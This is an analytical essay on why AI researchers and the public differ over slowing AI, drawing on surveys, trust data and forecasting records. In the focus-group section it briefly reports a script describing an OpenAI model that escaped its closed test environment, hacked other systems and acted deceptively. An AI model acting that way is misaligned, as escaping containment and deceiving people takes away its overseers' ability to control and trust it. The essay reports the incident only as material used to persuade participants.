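The researcher switches sides when H exceeds 150, and the driver does so when B exceeds 2. If a delay makes patients lose 4 units, the driver switches when the patients' losses count for more than half as much as the driver's own.

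Information about risk affects the researcher and the original driver differently. Evidence that slowing would cut the risk by four points would change the researcher's mind. The driver loses nothing by waiting, so slowing is worthwhile to them if it reduces the risk at all, and proof that the reduction was only a tenth as large would not change their answer. If many people are in the driver's position, reassurance about the danger will have little effect on support for slowing.

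### How scientists and the public see the risks and benefits

In *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted American AI scientists and members of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results.

| View of AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (high benefit, low risk) | 20.6% | 4.4% |
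| Ambivalent (high benefit, high risk) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Sceptical (low benefit, high risk) | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous (middling on both) | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent (low on both) | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Adding the ambivalent and sceptical rows shows that 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks. But 62% of scientists saw high benefits, compared with 26% of the public. The groups differed by about 4 points on risk and 36 on benefit.

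*Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), an earlier analysis of the scientists' answers, describes a survey emailed to 29,655 authors of AI papers at American institutions in March and April 2022, of whom 8% responded. The public's answers came from a nationally representative survey of 2,700 adults in early 2020. Both groups rated the likelihood of ten effects of AI from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). Scientists averaged 4.62 across the five harms, and the public averaged 4.64. Across the five benefits, scientists averaged 4.78 and the public 3.88, with the widest difference on whether AI would strengthen the American economy (5.2 compared with 3.7).

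These averages are more trustworthy than the sizes of the classes, which depend on the sorting method. Bao's earlier analysis put 21% of the scientists in the sceptical class, more than twice the later figure. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and the two-year gap between them could have affected the comparison.

Bao also asked scientists whether advancing AI quickly was more important than protecting society from its unknown risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 2.29, and even the most supportive class averaged 2.70. Most of them evidently didn't put speed ahead of safety in principle. The ambivalent class saw similar risks to the sceptical class but expected more benefits, and was less opposed to putting speed first (2.29 compared with 1.83). The decision rule predicts this pattern, though the sceptical scientists were also more left-wing, which may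 explain part of the difference.

For each point more conservative scientists were on a five-point scale, their odds of being sceptical rather than ambivalent about their own field were about a quarter lower. Scientists who deferred more to scientific authority, which Bao measured by agreement that "scientists know best what is good for the public", saw lower risks and higher benefits. These effects were small. All the personal, political and professional factors in the analysis together explained only 10% of the variation in perceived risk and 12% in perceived benefit.

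Ideology is also unlikely to explain why scientists are keener on AI than the public. The scientists were left of centre on average, and among both scientists and the public, people on the left tend to be warier of AI. If ideology were the only difference between the groups, the scientists would probably be warier than the public.

Stated priorities are better evidence of values than predictions are. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to weigh an AI system's accuracy against explanations of its decisions, and found that they were less concerned about explanations than the British public. Bao cites a 2022 study in which Americans considered safety, performance and privacy the most important features of responsible AI, while people who work on AI put fairness first. The two groups seem to have different priorities, but neither study shows that those priorities lead them to prefer different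 speeds of AI development.

### Who expects to gain

YouGov (2026) found in May that 64% of Americans thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, while 28% thought it somewhat likely and 8% very likely. More Democrats (48%) than Republicans (31%) called such gains very unlikely. Most people who doubted that everyone would gain were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects (69%), while most who thought shared gains likely were optimistic (55%).

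The question is demanding, because an economist who expects AI to make nearly everyone richer could still doubt that it will benefit everyone. A large majority of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues had a similar worry, that some people would benefit more than others. The groups differ more over whether they expect AI to benefit them personally. In a survey by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 76% of experts and 24% of the public said AI was more likely to benefit than harm them. Education seems to matter within the public too. Research!America found that American graduates are more likely than non-graduates to say AI benefits them.

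Across age groups in YouGov's poll, views on AI's pace matched expectations of shared gains better than they matched worries about jobs. Adults under 30 were the most worried about losing work that they or their families depend on, with 60% at least somewhat worried. Yet they were also the most likely to expect shared gains, and 64% of them said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 or over. This suggests that B, the benefits lost by delay, influences views on pace at least as much as the fear of harm. However, this evidence only compares age groups, and other polls have found young adults to be among the most cautious.

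### What people would give up for safety

Most trade-off polls don't tell respondents how much safety they would gain, so respondents have to guess. In April 2026, for example, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that a majority of American voters preferred stricter regulation even if the country might lose its lead. A voter could give that answer because they strongly dislike risk or because they believe regulation works very well.

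An Australian survey removed much of this ambiguity by stating the probabilities. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 80% of 933 respondents would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Anyone who follows the decision rule and supports the 10-year delay for this 4.5-point reduction must consider the catastrophe more than 22 times as bad as the delay (1 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 22). A 50-year delay also had majority support. Half of the respondents would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, which implies that they thought the catastrophe more than 100 times as bad as losing those benefits.

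Few respondents will have done this arithmetic, and some might have given the same answers if the reduction had been half a point. But a ratio of 22 is not very extreme when one side of the comparison could include billions of deaths. Many AI researchers might accept the same trade-off if they believed the numbers. The Australian result can't show that the public has unusual values unless researchers answer the same question.

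Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment with invented regulations also tested what people would trade for safety. In this *conjoint experiment*, the features of each regulation varied at random so that the researchers could measure how much each feature affected people's choices. The 12-point preference for safety is an average over all the pairs. Lundgren and Tallberg note that both regulations had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so the aim couldn't affect those choices. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the regulation aimed at safety roughly 60% of the time.

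That 60% is well below the share who choose caution in American trade-off polls, which is often about 80%. It covers seven countries, and the preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, so the figure for those three would be higher. Respondents also had to consider who would write the rules and whether they would be national or international, and people may focus less on safety when a question gives them other things to care about. The preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and it didn't depend on whether respondents were left-wing or right-wing. It was weaker among well-off professionals, but the experiment doesn't show whether they cared less about safety or expected more from innovation.

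People who are more willing to take risks in general also tend to support AI development more. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, without mentioning AI. Each extra point was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement that AI should be developed further, so the most and least cautious people differed by about two points. If AI researchers are more willing to take risks than average, this could explain some of the gap, but the survey didn't cover them separately.

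In economists' models, how much it is worth giving up to avoid AI risk can depend heavily on values, even when the probabilities are fixed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much consumption a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up to remove the risk from AI. On one assumption about how much extra wealth improves people's lives, the planner would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If extinction would come only after 100 years, the amount depends much more on how heavily the planner discounts the future, which AI expertise cannot settle. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a loss a century away counts for about 37% of its full weight, but at 3% it counts for only 5%.

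### Chosen and imposed risks

The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that people might also weigh the same danger differently depending on whether they chose it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he estimated the risk of death per hour from activities such as skiing, flying and using electric power, and compared it with their benefits in money. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those someone else imposes on them, such as running a power station next door.

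The exact ratio deserves little trust because Starr inferred what people accept from the risks they already lived with, and people may not know about those risks or be able to avoid them. When Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly in 1978, they found that people considered many existing risks too high. But people still tolerated more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefits, which supports Starr's basic distinction.

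Some of this double standard may be a mistake. Drivers feel in control of their cars and so may underestimate the chance of a crash. But it also reflects a defensible value. People who choose a risk can decide whether the reward is worth it to them, while someone who imposes a risk on others takes that decision away and may also keep the reward. This is one reason a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that will very probably help.

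AI researchers chose their field and most expect to gain from it, whereas most of the public had no say in whether companies built advanced AI. In the worked example, the researcher would switch sides if they counted an imposed harm as just over one and a half times as bad as a chosen one. A member of the public who gave even that modest weight to consent could reasonably disagree with an expert who gave it none.

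Slowing AI imposes risks too. A patient who dies waiting for a drug that faster progress would have produced didn't agree to the delay. People who think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one will give this less weight, but it still counts. The distinction between chosen and imposed risk is therefore a reason to be more cautious about building dangerous systems, but it doesn't determine how long everyone should wait.

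### Whether low expectations are values or mistakes

One objection to explaining the gap by values is that B depends on facts. Bao asked how *likely* AI was to improve health and the economy, not how much respondents cared about either. If AI will make most people healthier and richer, a public that expects otherwise is wrong, and its smaller B reflects that mistake. Heavy users are more optimistic, which gives the objection some support.

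People's feelings about AI may also affect how they rate both its risks and its benefits. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a pattern across many technologies in which people who consider something useful also tend to consider it safe. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covered 71 possible uses and effects of AI, perceived risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.52. Overall judgements correlated slightly more strongly with perceived benefit (0.90) than with perceived risk (−0.80). Someone who dislikes AI may therefore report both low benefits and high risks, and the ratings don't show whether the dislike came before or after those judgements.

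The objection is strong for questions about the whole country but weak for questions about personal benefit. An AI researcher and a truck driver can disagree about whether AI will be good for them personally and both be right, because AI may raise the researcher's pay and end the driver's job. Technical knowledge is also little help in predicting who will receive the gains, which depends on taxes, wages and competition between companies. But if the two groups disagree about whether AI will strengthen the national economy, they can't both be right.

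People can agree on a correct forecast of national gains and still disagree about values. Two people may both expect AI to make the country 10% richer, with most of the money going to shareholders. One may consider that a large benefit because the country is richer overall, and the other a small one because most families will hardly notice.

### Data that would separate values from beliefs

The simplest test would be to ask both groups how likely a grave harm is with and without slowing, and what gains they expect for themselves and for the country. Researchers could then compare experts and members of the public who gave the same answers. If the two groups still differed over slowing after this matching, different values would be the most likely explanation.

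A choice experiment would be better still, because respondents could be given the facts instead of relying on their own forecasts. Each question would vary the reduction in risk, the length of the delay, who receives the gains and whether other countries also slow down. If experts and the public made the same choices when given the same facts, their usual disagreement would come from different beliefs about those facts. The experiment would need about 770 respondents from each group to measure the difference between them to within ±5 points on a single question, far fewer than the 4,260 researchers in the UCL survey.

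Respondents might not believe the stated numbers. A researcher who thinks slowing is useless may reject it even when told that it would greatly reduce risk. Asking respondents afterwards whether they accepted the premises would help identify these people. Half the respondents could also be told that everyone would receive an equal share of AI's profits. If this sharply reduced support for slowing among the public but hardly changed it among experts, much of the public's support would come from concern about who gets the profits.

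## Testing whether distrust of interested experts explains the gap

Most people can't inspect an AI system, so they depend on experts who can, many of whom work for companies that sell AI. A person who discounts what these experts say could want slower development than the experts do, even if both have the same values and the person has made no mistake about AI.

### What an interested expert's word is worth

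Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the present pace of AI is safe. A disinterested expert would call it safe 90% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it is not. On hearing "safe" from this expert, the listener should raise their belief to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%

An expert who profits from a fast pace also says "safe" 90% of the time if that pace is safe, but 60% of the time if it is not. The same calculation then gives a 60% chance (0.45 ÷ 0.75) that the pace is safe when this expert says so. The result is the same whether the expert is lying or engaging in wishful thinking.

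A listener who wants AI slowed whenever the chance of danger is above 30% would not want it slowed after hearing the disinterested expert, whose reassurance lowers the listener's estimate to 18%. The same listener would still want it slowed after hearing only the interested expert, whose reassurance leaves the estimate at 40%. Four interested experts would reassure the listener as much as one disinterested expert only if they had reached their views independently, which colleagues at one company seldom do.

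A warning from an interested expert is much stronger evidence than a reassurance. The table assumes that each expert either says "safe" or gives a warning, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| What the listener hears | How often, if the pace is safe | How often, if it is not | Belief that the pace is safe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert says "safe" | 90% | 20% | 82% |
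| Interested expert says "safe" | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Disinterested expert warns | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| Interested expert warns | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Interested expert warns, when warnings also pay | 30% | 40% | 43% |

If distrust of interested experts explains the gap, university researchers' views should be closer to the public's than company researchers' views are. People who distrust these experts should also support slowing AI development more than people who trust them do, and company leaders' warnings should persuade the public more than their reassurances do.

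### Trust in companies and their executives

Gallup found in 2026 that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%, and 41% had no trust at all. Perrigo reports that in a British poll YouGov ran for ControlAI in January 2025, 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation.

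An older American figure is even more lopsided. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 82% of 1,001 voters surveyed in July 2023 didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute sponsored the poll, and its press release about the results, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, also announced the institute's launch as an advocate for AI policy.

None of these questions measures whether people believe a company that says its AI is safe. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and shops. The 82% could include people who think executives are honest but still want someone else to check their work. The British question comes closest because it concerns what executives say, though some of the other 91% were probably unsure rather than distrustful.

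CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults in which large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to gain power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine and to make everyday tasks simpler. Many respondents must therefore have seen both good and bad motives. That is a reason to discount what companies say, but not to ignore it.

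### Doubts about the regulator

Trust in government is also low. In the same poll, CBS News found that two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would "certainly" or "probably" not make sure AI is used appropriately. In Britain, Autonomy Institute's *Polling* (2025) reports that 55% of 1,072 adults surveyed in January 2025 didn't trust Prime Minister Keir Starmer to ensure that AI benefits society as a whole, while 35% did. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, the most common view was that neither American party could do a good job on AI.

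This is a problem for people who want more regulation, because someone has to write and enforce the rules. Party loyalty explains some of the doubt. Republicans, whose party held the White House, were divided on the CBS question, while Democrats and independents were mostly doubtful. But party loyalty doesn't explain why people want more rules anyway. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country.

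People who distrust one regulator can prefer another. Public Citizen cites a May 2025 Echelon Insights poll in which likely voters trusted the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. It also reports that 72% of adults in Gallup's 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project wanted independent experts to test AI products for safety. People can also support particular rules rather than regulation in general. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy, were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some liberals liked the measures but feared that companies would flout them or that the government would enforce them badly.

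Distrust can therefore reduce support for slowing as well as raise it. A slowdown that the government enforces badly removes little risk, so Δp in the decision rule is small, but the benefits lost by delay may be nearly as large as under a well-enforced one. A person who trusts nobody might reasonably decide that slowing isn't worthwhile.

### Who goes into AI, and how close they are to it

Experts can mislead even without a financial interest, because people who expect good things from AI are more likely to work on it. In Pew's 2024 survey, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Selection alone would produce that difference if people with positive expectations were about six times as likely as everyone else to become AI experts, since the odds of a positive expectation are 56 to 44 among experts and 17 to 83 among the public. In the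 2023 figures on pace, 72% of voters and 34.7% of researchers preferred slower progress. Selection would produce that gap if people who didn't prefer slower progress were about five times as likely to become researchers as those who did.

Selection on that scale is unlikely, and some optimism must come from the work itself. Selection also doesn't show that the optimists are wrong, since people may enter a field because they have correctly seen its promise. But if most pessimists chose other careers, agreement among the remaining experts is weaker evidence than it looks.

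How close experts are to the technology may also matter. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear missile guidance, proposed a *certainty trough*, in which uncertainty is lowest among people one step removed from a technology. These people use or promote it but mostly see the finished results, so they are more confident than the people who build it and know its flaws. Outsiders who distrust the institutions behind the technology are also uncertain about it.

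If MacKenzie's idea applies to AI, the public and the people who build the most capable systems could both be warier than the researchers in between. The company leaders and staff who called for a slower pace in 2026 fit this pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues say that their 2024 survey also supports the idea, because it found more uncertainty among researchers than the public debate suggests. But they didn't compare how certain researchers were at different distances from the technology. Company researchers, who are probably the nearest to it, were more likely than university researchers to say that the public worries too much, which doesn't fit MacKenzie's idea.

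A typical respondent is also hard to classify. A hospital scientist who publishes on AI for reading X-rays works closely with one kind of AI but has little contact with the systems that worry Amodei. Uncertainty also doesn't imply support for a slower pace, because a person who doubts that AI will work well may see little need to slow it down.

### University and company researchers

The first prediction holds for trust, since Pew's university experts were as sceptical of AI companies as the public was. It holds only slightly for expectations. Compared with company experts, university experts were 8 points less likely to expect AI to be good for the country, and the public was 46 points less likely.

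Other academics are also suspicious of the companies. The headline advice from Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) of computer science professors at leading American universities was not to trust technology chief executives on AI. Most researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues worried that the technology industry had too much control over research priorities.

A company salary therefore seems to explain little of the experts' optimism, but university researchers may have other interests, such as company grants, hopes of a company job, or a desire to see their own field flourish. A full test would also need figures on the preferred pace of AI development, broken down by employer, which neither Pew's survey nor the published UCL results include.

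### Distrust and support for slowing among individuals

The best test of the second prediction is *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which analyses a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The survey measured trust in AI companies by asking whether people trusted the companies, whether they thought the creators of AI put safety over profits, and whether they thought those creators could control every present and future version of AI.

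People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI development. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support, after controlling for age, gender, income, education, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in the government and in AI itself. Controlling for how risky people thought AI was reduced the 0.27 to 0.14. This fits the distrust explanation, in which people who discount reassurance come to see AI as more dangerous. But seeing AI as dangerous may also make people trust its makers less, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

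The trust measure also partly measures perceived risk, because someone may doubt that any company can control all future AI without doubting the companies' honesty.

By a rough calculation, distrust might explain about ten points of a gap of 20 to 35 points, or roughly a third to a half. The average trust score was 3.34 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.83. Raising everyone's score by one standard deviation would take the average to about 5.2, turning a mildly distrustful public into a trusting one. If that caused the 0.27 fall in support, and opinions follow a bell curve, a 64% majority for slowing would shrink to about 54%. However, some of the link must come from support for slowing reducing trust, and even a ten-point drop would require an enormous change in public trust.

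A larger problem is that Pew found experts had almost as little confidence in AI companies as the public did. If distrust alone made people want a slowdown, experts should want one nearly as much as the public does. Distrust can explain the gap only if experts rely less on what companies tell them because they can check for themselves. That is plausible for claims about how well a published model works, but much less so for claims about what a company will do under pressure from its rivals.

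In *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, Li, Zheng and Xu (2025) found that among 981 American adults, trust predicted opinions of AI more strongly than media use or knowledge did. This fits the idea that people judge AI partly by whom and what they trust, though an opinion of AI is not the same as a view on how fast it should be developed.

Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, by contrast, found no significant link between support for AI regulation and trust in either technology firms or government. But they controlled for perceived risk, which would hide any effect of distrust that comes from making AI seem more dangerous. They also asked whether AI "requires regulation", and a person can trust a company and still think it needs rules. So their result weakens the case that distrust drives demand for regulation more than the case that it drives support for slowing.

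Trust in government is harder to interpret. In the 2023 American survey, each standard deviation of trust in government was associated with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI, but this measure of trust included whether governments have the power to regulate AI. With a single question about trusting governments, the effect was only 0.09. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* also found that, without controls for other variables, people who trusted governments supported slowing less, because they tended to trust companies too. People seem to support slowing partly because they think a government can enforce it, whether or not they trust the government in general.

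### Experiments that vary the source

Testing the third prediction requires an experiment in which people read the same message about AI from different sources. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran one with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI helps the environment, others read that AI harms it, and a control group read nothing. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist.

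The content of the message affected beliefs far more than its source did. On a scale from −100 to 100 for AI's expected effect on the environment, the positive message raised beliefs by about 20 points whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. The negative message lowered them by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. But neither source had an obvious stake in the answer. The experiment therefore shows that changing the messenger's profession makes little difference, but not what would have happened if the positive message had come from an AI company.

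Citing experts may not be persuasive in any case. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 500 Americans, who estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar, read one argument for taking the risk seriously, and then estimated again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. One reader suggested this was because it mentioned experts giving a 5% chance of extinction. The median respondent had started at 11%, so a person who trusted the experts completely should have become less worried. The rankings are not very reliable, though, because an argument about AI and music production, which had nothing to do with danger, did better than two of the real arguments.

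The focus groups that Engagious ran in July and August 2026 come closer to testing whether people distrust interested sources. Participants used dials to record their reactions as they heard scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script replaced the three executives' warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its closed test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Participants found this much more persuasive, and many were horrified. They did not believe a separate script that promised better health, more food and a stronger economy.

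The pattern fits the prediction, since people gave more credit to the executives' warnings than to the optimistic promises. But Engagious did not assign participants to the scripts at random, and the August script changed in other ways too, such as adding an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Engagious was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, so it may not have written the strongest case for optimism. The subject of the warnings could also have put people off. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective.

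Company leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, which provided a rough natural test. If warnings against a speaker's own interest are very persuasive, support for slowing AI development should have jumped. AP-NORC found 64% support in late September, no higher than the 65% YouGov found at the start of June. The questions differed slightly, and many people may not have heard the warnings within two weeks, but the polls show no sign of a large effect.

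A better experiment would give people a reassurance or a warning about the pace of AI, from either a company executive or a scientist with no stake in the industry, and then ask whether AI development should be slowed. If the distrust explanation is right, the executive's reassurance should change people's answers much less than the scientist's, but the executive's warning should have most of the effect of the scientist's warning.

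### When warnings also pay

A warning is strong evidence only if it goes against the speaker's interest. A company that says its product could threaten humanity also advertises how powerful the product is, and the regulation it calls for can burden smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. In a 2023 Axios survey, many computer science professors suspected that big AI companies backed regulation to lock out newcomers.

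David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative feelings about the technology. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic received early investment from two of the most influential donors to the AI safety movement, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Groups that warn about AI can therefore share funders with a company that builds it. Sacks has an interest too, since he recently started his own political fund devoted to AI.

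The last row of the table shows how this suspicion weakens a warning. If an executive would warn 30% of the time even when the pace is safe, because warnings attract investors or hurt competitors, a warning lowers the listener's belief in safety only from 50% to 43%. Without that motive, the belief would fall to 20%. Conservatives in the focus groups may have reasoned this way. If so, they weren't ignoring evidence when they dismissed the executives' warnings but took the OpenAI incident seriously, because outsiders can confirm an incident regardless of anyone's motives.

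For the same reason, the outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September could be more convincing than any executive's statement, provided the companies neither choose nor pay them.

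## Testing whether the public judges the risk better

People can be right to discount a company's reassurance without judging the danger any better than the company does. The better-calibration explanation is that the public wants AI slowed because it judges the risk more accurately than experts do. Forecasters have good methods for checking such claims, but these methods need a record of past predictions, and the public's record on AI is short.

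### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but that alone doesn't make their forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The *Brier score* also rewards people for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It takes the difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the differences and averages them. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI model will pass a medical exam this year and a 30% chance that Congress will pass an AI law. The model passes, but the law doesn't. The forecaster's score is

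[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²] ÷ 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

Lower scores are better, with a perfect forecaster scoring 0 and someone who always says 50% scoring 0.25. In one comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives scores of 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model in its sample.

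Nobody can calculate such a score for the 64% of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. That answer doesn't specify an event or a date, and it reflects people's values as well as their beliefs about risk.

Stated probabilities wouldn't solve the problem, because a catastrophe happens once or never. Suppose an expert puts the chance of one this century at 5% and a truck driver puts it at 15%. If the century passes safely, the expert's squared error is 0.0025 and the driver's is 0.0225, so the expert scores better even if 15% was the right figure. If the catastrophe happens, the driver scores better, with 0.7225 against the expert's 0.9025, but there may be no survivors to compare the forecasts. Reliably telling a 5% risk from a 15% risk would take several dozen comparable cases. The remaining tests are indirect and compare how well each group has predicted other things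 about AI.

### The researchers' record

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers forecast when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if the lab chose to. The table compares some of the combined forecasts with what AI could do in December 2026.

| Milestone | Forecast in October 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
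|---|---|---|
| Solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem without more human input | Even chance by 2050 | Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, with Alpöge guiding the approach |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems that top journals would publish | Even chance by 2045 | One guided proof doesn't settle it, but 2045 looks very late |
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | Even chance by 2028 | Not yet due, but AI was doing three-hour software tasks fairly reliably by May |
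| Outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, even chance by 2047 | Not reached |

The forecasts for mathematics look much too late, because going from guided proofs to unguided ones is unlikely to take another 24 years.

A single surprise doesn't prove bad calibration, however. If the chance of solving such a problem were the same every year, an even chance within 27 years would mean about a 7% chance within three. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 7% likely should happen about one time in 14, and this could have been one of them. A proper check would score all 39 tasks, including those AI still can't do.

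The researchers' revisions also suggest that their forecasts are unreliable. The date by which they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year in the previous six. A large revision can be a sensible response to news such as the release of ChatGPT. But forecasters who keep revising in the same direction should have anticipated the next revision and included it in their earlier forecast.

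The researchers have revised their forecasts in both directions. Predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and later for the other 11. In the published version of the survey, Grace and colleagues also found that 15 of the 18 tasks first included in 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys. So researchers have sometimes expected too much of AI, or at least thought they had.

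One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in a survey with AI's scores on several tests at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 points above the forecast. Forecasters can apparently extend a trend by one year, which is much easier than predicting where it will lead in 30 years.

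Experts who underestimate the pace of AI progress probably underestimate the danger too. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. An expert who holds both views and then shifts 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress should raise their overall estimate of the danger by 1.6 points (0.2 × 8). That would support the public's judgment of the risk if the public had predicted the rapid progress.

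### What the public expected

The same panel includes members of the public and superforecasters, who answer the same questions as the experts. The table gives median forecasts.

| Forecast | Date of survey | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 2025 | 50% | 75% | – |
| Share of US work hours with help from generative AI in 2030 | 2025 | 10% | 18% | – |
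| Year when AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | April–May 2026 | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | May–June 2026 | 35% | 62% | 70% |

The public expected slower progress than experts did on most questions, and so far the experts' forecasts look more accurate. AI's best FrontierMath score was already about 41% at the end of 2025, which makes the public's forecast of 50% five years later look far too low. Careless answers don't seem to explain the public's lower forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and finds that neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

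In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public and experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The public's median forecast was 3 hours and the experts' was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, AI had passed the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the experts'.

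The public and experts did equally badly on the question closest to the Riemann proof. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report from the same panel, covers forecasts made in August and September 2025 by 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, and the public's forecasts were similar. If the Riemann proof counts, a 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. Some experts were thinking of the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award, so their low forecasts partly reflect doubts about the timing of the award.

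In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. People may misremember what they expected, but hindsight usually makes events seem more predictable than they were, so the share who were surprised by AI's speed could be higher than 51%. Surprise is a good reason to want a slower pace, but it is poor evidence that the public foresaw how AI would develop.

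The forecasts of harm are harder to reconcile with the explanation that the public is better calibrated. The panel's question defined a major harm event as one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The public thought this much less likely than experts did, and superforecasters thought it even more likely than experts did. Pew's 2024 survey found the public more worried than experts, but its question didn't define "major harm."

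The panel's public members may not be typical of the public. In spring 2026, 42% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public in Pew's 2024 survey. People who volunteer to make forecasts about AI every month are probably more enthusiastic about it than most people. A more typical sample might expect more harm, but there is no obvious reason it would forecast better.

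### Whether accurate forecasters worry more

Another test is whether people who forecast near-term events well are also more worried about catastrophe. If they were, their accuracy would be a reason to take the worry seriously.

The data come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

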